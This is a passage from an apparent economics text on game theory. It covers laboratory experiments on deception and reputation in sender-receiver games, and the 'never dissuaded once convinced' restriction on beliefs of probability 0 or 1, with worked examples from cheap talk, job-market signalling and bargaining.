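Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that three quarters of the players reason coarsely. A coarse receiver knows that humans lie half the time on average and assumes that they do so in every period, so four true reports nearly convince him that he faces a computer. They chose three quarters to match the 28 percent, so the match is not evidence for the theory. Sessions with changed conditions provide better evidence. In equilibrium, the share of senders who wait should rise to 18 percent when the fifth period counts ten times as much, and fall to 7.5 percent when only 10 percent of senders are computers. The observed share hardly moved in either case, as the coarse theory predicts.

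Some features of the design make the equilibrium harder to reach. In the standard sessions, receivers didn't know the senders' payoffs, and the software made each human sender lie 9, 10 or 11 times in 20 periods. Telling receivers about the payoffs made little difference in the first two plays, although they learned somewhat in later ones. The working paper, Ettinger and Jehiel's *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (2016), reports that when the game ended after the fifth period, only 5 percent of senders waited until that period to lie. Neither theory explains this result. In equilibrium the later periods should make no difference, because every human sender has already lied by the end of the fifth.

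Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, tested whether the prospect of future dealings keeps a known sender honest. An investment opportunity is good or bad with equal probability, and after hearing the sender's advice the receiver invests fully, partially or not at all. The sender gets 1 for full investment, 1/3 for partial and 0 for none, whether the opportunity is good or bad. The receiver gets 1 for investing fully in a good opportunity or staying out of a bad one, 0 for the opposite mistakes, and 2/3 for investing partially. Without information, he invests partially. After each round, the game continues with probability 3/4.

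If the receiver makes full use of honest advice, the sender averages 1/2, only 1/6 more than under babbling. The expected value of future trust is then 3 × 1/6 = 0.5, less than the 1 she gains by calling a bad opportunity good. If the receiver instead invests partially when she admits that an opportunity is bad, her average rises to 2/3. Future trust is then worth 3 × 1/3 = 1, more than the 2/3 she now gains by lying. Wilson and Vespa call the sender's extra payoff an information rent.

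Most pairs failed to find this arrangement. In the last eight games of each session, senders told the truth about bad opportunities only 26 percent of the time, and receivers invested fully in 28 percent of the good ones. Across all games, senders with a fixed partner lied 11 percentage points less often than those who met a new partner each round, but the difference was not statistically significant. Showing receivers what the sender would have said in the other state raised truth-telling only to 32 percent.

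Letting the pairs chat had a much larger effect. Senders then told the truth about bad opportunities 80 percent of the time, and receivers invested fully in 86 percent of the good ones. The pairs mentioned the information rent in about three quarters of the chats, but they clearly mentioned a punishment for breaking the agreement in only 7 percent.

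## Beliefs of exactly 0 or 1

The receiver becomes certain after a single false report in Sobel's game, which exposes the enemy, or a single b in the running example, which reveals the bad state. Duraj and He require him to stay certain until he learns the truth. Bayes' rule doesn't always require this, though it seems like common sense for someone who has just seen proof. In a longer version of the friend-or-enemy game, the requirement changes what the analyst predicts.

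### Where Bayes' rule is silent

Each message multiplies the receiver's odds of G by s(G)/s(B), the ratio of the message's probabilities in states G and B. At a belief of 0 the odds are 0, so the belief stays at 0 after any message the sender sometimes uses in B, however much more often she uses it in G.

A belief close to 0 or 1 can still change a lot. Suppose the receiver's belief in G is 0.001, and he hears a message that the sender always uses in G but only one time in a thousand in B. His belief rises to about 1/2. If she never uses the message in B, his belief rises to 1.

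If he is certain of B and hears a message that the sender never uses in B, the formula gives 0/0. He can conclude either that the state is B and the sender departed from her strategy, or that he was wrong to be certain, and the formula doesn't determine which. The same problem arises at a belief of 1 when he hears a message that she never uses in G.

If Bayes' rule has taken the receiver's belief in G to 0 at some history, the sender's strategy never leads to that history in state G. The receiver can therefore be certain and wrong only after a deviation. What the sender can still achieve then depends on whether the receiver can revise his belief.

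### The support restriction

The support of a belief is the set of states to which it gives positive probability. Under the support restriction, this set may shrink over time but never grow. With two states, a belief of 0 or 1 is therefore permanent. Bargaining theorists also call this rule "never dissuaded once convinced".

In the news-utility game, every message gives the sender the same payoff once the belief has stopped moving, so every one-step check passes. In the five-step construction, the rule therefore leaves only 6 of the 63 histories to check.

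In cheap talk, the analyst gets this benefit without an extra assumption. In the running example, the coin toss after b already keeps the belief at 0. More generally, at any history where the receiver is certain of B, the players can treat each message that the sender never uses in B as a synonym for one that she does use. This removes some of her options after a deviation and adds none, so no deviation becomes more attractive. The support restriction therefore excludes no equilibrium outcome in finite games of pure cheap talk.

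If messages have different costs, as in Spence's model, or if the receiver can check them against the facts, synonyms don't work and the restriction is a real assumption.

### What small mistakes allow

Kreps and Wilson's trembles show that the restriction doesn't follow from the usual conditions on beliefs. In the running example, suppose the sender babbles after b by always saying b, so that the history (b, g) is off-path. In state B she opens with b 72 percent of the time, as before, and in state G she opens with b only by mistake, with probability ε². After b, she says g by mistake with probability ε in G and ε⁴ in B.

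| ε | Belief in G after b | Belief in G after b, then g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.933 |
| 0.01 | 0.00014 | 0.993 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000014 | 0.999 |
| limit | 0 | 1 |

The first message makes G very unlikely, because the sender rarely opens with b in that state. But in B she even more rarely follows b with g, so the second message outweighs the first. The belief in G after (b, g) is ε³/(ε³ + 0.72ε⁴) = 1/(1 + 0.72ε), which approaches 1 as ε goes to 0. Bayes' rule holds at every step. In the limit, the belief after b is 0 and the size of the earlier probability is lost, so the jump from 0 to 1 only looks like a contradiction.

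Other error rates give other beliefs. If the sender in B says g by mistake with probability ε³, the limiting belief is about 0.58. If that probability is ε², the belief stays at 0.

The weaker conditions can't imply the restriction either. Watson notes that Kreps and Wilson's condition implies both his own plain consistency and the requirements of Fudenberg and Tirole, so these weaker conditions allow any jump in beliefs that Kreps and Wilson's condition allows.

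### Reviving hope in the running example

Suppose we drop the restriction in the running example and let the receiver's belief in G be p after (b, g) but stay at 0 after (b, b). The table gives the sender's payoffs from her second message onwards, with λ = 3.

| p | In G, from g | In G, from b | In B, from g | In B, from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.366 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.414 | 1 | −1.414 | 0 |
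| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

In state B, saying g after b raises the receiver's belief to p, which gains √p now but loses λ√p when he learns the truth. The net loss is (λ − 1)√p, so the sender says b. In state G, she prefers g whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, because the receiver then gets his good news in two parts. Her strategy after b in state G must change from b to g. The history (b, g) remains off-path because she never opens with b in state G, so the analyst can still choose p.

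The equilibrium outcome doesn't change. In state G the sender still opens with g, because no later rise in the belief could make up for the loss from opening with b. In state B she would never use the chance to raise the belief later, so she is still indifferent between the two opening messages.

With more periods, a sender in B might try to raise the belief from 0 in several steps. She doesn't gain from this either, provided the receiver resumes updating after the surprise. At any belief q, Bayes' rule then implies that she uses at least one message in B that doesn't raise the belief. By backward induction from the last message, her payoff from belief q is at most μ(−q), because a fall in two parts hurts her at least as much as the same fall all at once. Raising the belief from 0 to p therefore gives her at most μ(p) + μ(−p), which is at most zero under loss aversion.

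In a long game, it is harder to keep a sender in the good state, G, from opening with b. Suppose the sender speaks 20 times and the belief after (b, g) is 0.00029. If each later step multiplies the belief by 25/16, the factor that leaves a sender in B indifferent, it reaches 0.9 after 18 steps. A sender in G who opens with b then gets about 1.007 in total, slightly more than the 0.998 from opening with g and babbling afterwards. She gains by lowering the receiver's belief first and then raising it in small steps. An analyst can remove this gain by leaving the belief at 0 after b, which the coin toss does automatically. But the outcome is no longer an equilibrium for every belief the receiver could hold after an unexpected message.

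### A friend who is caught lying

In the friend-or-enemy game, the receiver checks each report against the state, so a lie can't be interchangeable with the truth. Suppose the game has a third period, with equal stakes in each period and no discounting, and let r be the prior probability that the sender is a friend. Suppose also that a friend always tells the truth and an enemy lies in the first period.

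The enemy gets r² now if she lies. The lie exposes her, so she gets 1/4 in each of the other two periods, for a total of r² + 1/2.

If she tells the truth instead, she gets (1 − r)² now, and the receiver wrongly becomes certain that she is a friend. In the second period he believes her report completely, so she lies and gets 1. He then learns the state and sees that she lied, which a friend never does, so Bayes' rule does not determine his new belief.

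Under the support restriction, he still believes that she is a friend. She lies to him again in the third period and gets another 1. Telling the truth first is then worth (1 − r)² + 2. For lying first to be at least as good, 2r − 1 would have to be at least 3/2, which is impossible for any probability r. The enemy therefore never lies with certainty in the first period.

If the observed lie takes the belief to 0 instead, the third period is worth only 1/4. Lying first is at least as good when

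r² + 1/2 ≥ (1 − r)² + 5/4,

which means that r must be at least 7/8. This is the same threshold as in the two-period game.

| Belief after the surprising lie, with r = 0.9 | Enemy's payoff from lying first | Enemy's payoff from truth first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.31 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 2.01 |

The enemy can't avoid this problem by mixing. If she told the truth in the first period with some small probability, a true report would leave the receiver slightly less than certain, and he would identify her by Bayes' rule after a later lie. With r = 0.9, the truth would then be worth at most 1.26 to her and a lie at least 1.31, so she would always lie. But if she always lies, the truth is worth 2.01 to her under the restriction. So no equilibrium with a consistently truthful friend satisfies the restriction at this prior.

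The trouble arises because the receiver suddenly treats evidence differently when the share of enemies falls to exactly zero. If one in a million of the senders who passed the first test were enemies, he would conclude from a later lie that the sender was an enemy, but if none were, the restriction would require him to keep believing that the sender was not an enemy.

Some equilibria obey the rule. In one, both kinds of sender babble in the first period and then play the two-period game. The receiver's expected loss over the three periods is 0.365, compared with 0.14 in the equilibrium where a lie takes his belief to 0. He gets no useful advice in the first period because the rule would require him to forgive a proven liar.

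Trembles permit both reactions to the lie. The receiver has to compare how often enemies tell the truth by mistake in the first period with how often friends lie by mistake in the second. If the two mistakes are equally common, his belief that the sender is a friend is still 0.9 after the lie, and the enemy again prefers to tell the truth in the first period. In general, if the lie lowers his belief to ρ, with ρ at least 1/2, the enemy lies in the first period only when the prior r is at least 3/4 + ρ²/2. A prior below 1 can meet this condition only if ρ is below about 0.71.

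There is good reason to choose a low ρ, because a friend loses more from the mistake than an enemy does. With r = 0.9 and a belief of 0 after the lie, the mistake lowers the enemy's payoff by 0.05 and the friend's by 1.25. A receiver who expects people to avoid a mistake more carefully when it would lower their payoff more will attribute the lie to an enemy.

### Buyers, workers and changes of mind

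The support restriction fits bargaining models well, because players in them usually learn by ruling out types of opponent. In *Sequential bargaining under asymmetric information*, Grossman and Perry (1986) studied a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer would gain from a deal. Buyers with high gains accept the seller's offer, those with medium gains make a counteroffer that the seller accepts, and those with low gains make one that the seller refuses. The process then repeats with the buyers who remain. Each round narrows the range of gains the seller considers possible, and backward induction is easier if the seller never reconsiders gains already ruled out.

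In *Switching Away From Probability One Beliefs* (Nöldeke and van Damme, 1990), Georg Nöldeke and Eric van Damme examined the rule in repeated signalling games and criticised its general use, calling the rule "rather dubious on a-priori grounds". They found that it generally produces "too much" pooling, meaning that different types of sender behave alike too often. They also thought that theorists shouldn't dismiss equilibria that violate the rule, because these may reflect genuine reputation effects. Both points apply to the friend-or-enemy game, where the rule leads to babbling in the first period and excludes an equilibrium in which the sender can lose a good reputation.

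But Nöldeke and van Damme (1990), in *Signalling in a Dynamic Labour Market*, also constructed an equilibrium in which abandoning a belief of 0 or 1 looks unreasonable. They used Spence's two types of worker, with productivity 1 and 2, and measured education by time spent at school. In the usual model, a productive worker stays at school for one unit of time and then earns 2, while an unproductive one skips school and earns 1.

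Earlier critics had objected that the first day at school would already show that a worker is productive, so firms would immediately compete for her and offer 2. But then unproductive workers would also enrol for a day, and firms could not learn a worker's type from her first day.

To study this objection, Nöldeke and van Damme let two firms make wage offers at the start of every period, while the worker is still at school. If each period lasts 0.1, waiting one period costs an unproductive worker 0.1 and a productive one 0.05. Suppose both firms first offer a wage of 0.92 and plan to offer 1 in the next period. An unproductive worker accepts at once, because waiting would leave her with 0.90. A productive worker waits, because she then gets 0.95. After one period, the firms are certain that a worker who is still at school is productive, yet they offer her only 1, which is half of what she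 produces.

The firms sustain this low wage by giving up a belief they held with certainty. If the worker refuses the wage of 1, they conclude that she is unproductive and keep offering 1, so she gains nothing by refusing. If one firm offers more and she refuses, they continue to believe that she is productive, and both offer 2 from then on. A firm that wants to hire her by itself must therefore pay at least 1.95, which leaves a profit of at most 0.05, less than the 1/2 it expects from keeping to the agreement.

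This is a sequential equilibrium, but the support restriction would exclude it. If the belief had to stay at 1, competition in the last period would raise the wage to 2, and by backward induction the earlier low offers would fail too. The restriction would not rule out all collusion, however. In another equilibrium, both types immediately accept a slightly low wage, and the firms' belief that the worker is productive never falls. That equilibrium satisfies the restriction, and the firms still profit.

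Nöldeke and van Damme propose instead that after a refusal neither type was expected to make, the firms must become certain that the worker is productive, because a productive worker loses less by waiting. Under this rule the belief never falls, so it never reaches 0, and it stays at 1 once it gets there. None of the equilibria just described satisfies the rule. In this model, the support restriction follows from an argument about which type would gain from an unexpected refusal, so it need not be a separate assumption.

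Full separation is impossible as long as periods have any length, but under their condition it is nearly complete when periods are short, which also answers the critics. Suppose the two types are equally common and a period lasts 0.1. An unproductive worker then refuses the first offer of 1 with probability 1/19, or about 5 percent, so a refusal raises the firms' belief that the worker is productive to 0.95. The firms make no acceptable offer for an average of 0.95 units of time, and then one of them offers 1.95. As the periods shrink, the probability that an unproductive worker goes to school approaches zero.

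The two cases differ in what the surprising act reveals. A productive worker loses less by refusing a wage than an unproductive one does, so a refusal is poor evidence that the worker is unproductive. An enemy gains by lying to someone who trusts him, while a friend loses, so a lie is good evidence that the sender is an enemy. A rule that treats all surprising acts the same way therefore gives the wrong belief in one of the two cases.

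### When no equilibrium obeys the rule

*Support restrictions and sequential equilibria* (Madrigal, Tan and Werlang, 1987) is devoted to this rule. A small example shows that some games have no equilibrium that satisfies it.

A job candidate is either trained or untrained. She decides whether to apply, and if she applies, she does a day's work by the new method or the old one. The employer watches and then keeps or dismisses her. He wants to keep only trained workers. A trained candidate prefers to apply and use the new method whatever the employer does. An untrained candidate gets 0 if she doesn't apply, 1 if she applies and he keeps her, and −1 if she applies and he dismisses her. Using the new method would lower her payoff by 3, so she always uses the old one.

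Suppose first that untrained candidates sometimes apply. Using the old method then proves that a worker is untrained, and the employer dismisses her, so she would do better not to apply.

Suppose instead that untrained candidates never apply. Then the employer is certain that anyone who applies is trained. Under the support restriction, he stays certain even if he sees the worker use the old method, so he retains the worker. An untrained candidate would therefore gain by applying. Both possibilities lead to a contradiction, so no perfect Bayesian equilibrium obeys the restriction. Without the restriction, the employer can revise his belief when he sees the old method. He then dismisses anyone who uses it, so untrained candidates don't apply.

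Other restrictions on beliefs can fail in this way too. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, point out that perfect sequential equilibrium, a more demanding concept that Grossman and Perry proposed, doesn't exist in their alternating-offer bargaining game when the players are patient enough.

Ausubel and colleagues describe an alternative that exists in every finite game and also uses extreme beliefs. In a game where the buyer values the good either highly or little, the seller must become certain after a surprising move that the buyer values it little, unless the move would give a high-value buyer as much as she gets in equilibrium. The justification is that a high-value buyer's mistakes are vanishingly rare compared with a low-value buyer's.

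### Certainty in a recent construction

Economists still build equilibria that rely on off-path beliefs of 1. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) study two players who take turns choosing between a safe option that pays nothing and a risky one that costs money to try. The risky option sometimes pays a prize if it is good and never does if it is bad. Each player sees the other's choices but not the other's prizes. A single prize proves that the option is good, so a player who has won one keeps choosing it. A player who has won nothing may also keep choosing it, to look successful and encourage the other to experiment.

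In Renault and colleagues' first sequential equilibrium, a player takes almost any departure from the plan as proof that the other player has succeeded, provided the other has tried the risky option at least once. The player who sees the departure then chooses the risky option forever, even if the departure was to choose the safe option, which a successful player would never do. Renault and colleagues accept that the equilibrium meets Kreps and Wilson's conditions but consider its beliefs unreasonable.

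They therefore require a player who sees the other choose the safe option to conclude that all the other's earlier attempts failed. This rule can move a belief away from 1. Suppose that both players initially think the risky option equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good one pays a prize half the time. For suitable costs and discounting, there is an equilibrium in which each player tries it once and player 1 then stops if he has failed. If player 1 tries it a second time, player 2 becomes certain that it is good, and tries it again even if her own first attempt failed. If player 1 then switches to the safe option, she concludes that both his attempts failed. If both of hers failed too, she knows of four failures, and her belief that the risky option is good falls from 1 to 1/17.

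Under the support restriction, she would remain certain and keep paying for the risky option. Renault and colleagues point to equilibria of this kind in a 2015 article by Paul Heidhues and colleagues, whose model also lets the players talk. Once one player has convinced the other by announcing a success, the other stays convinced even after seeing the first choose the safe option. Renault and colleagues exclude such behaviour, but their stricter requirement on beliefs makes equilibria harder to construct. The game always has a sequential equilibrium without randomisation. With reasonable beliefs, an equilibrium still always exists, but for some priors and costs the players have to randomise.
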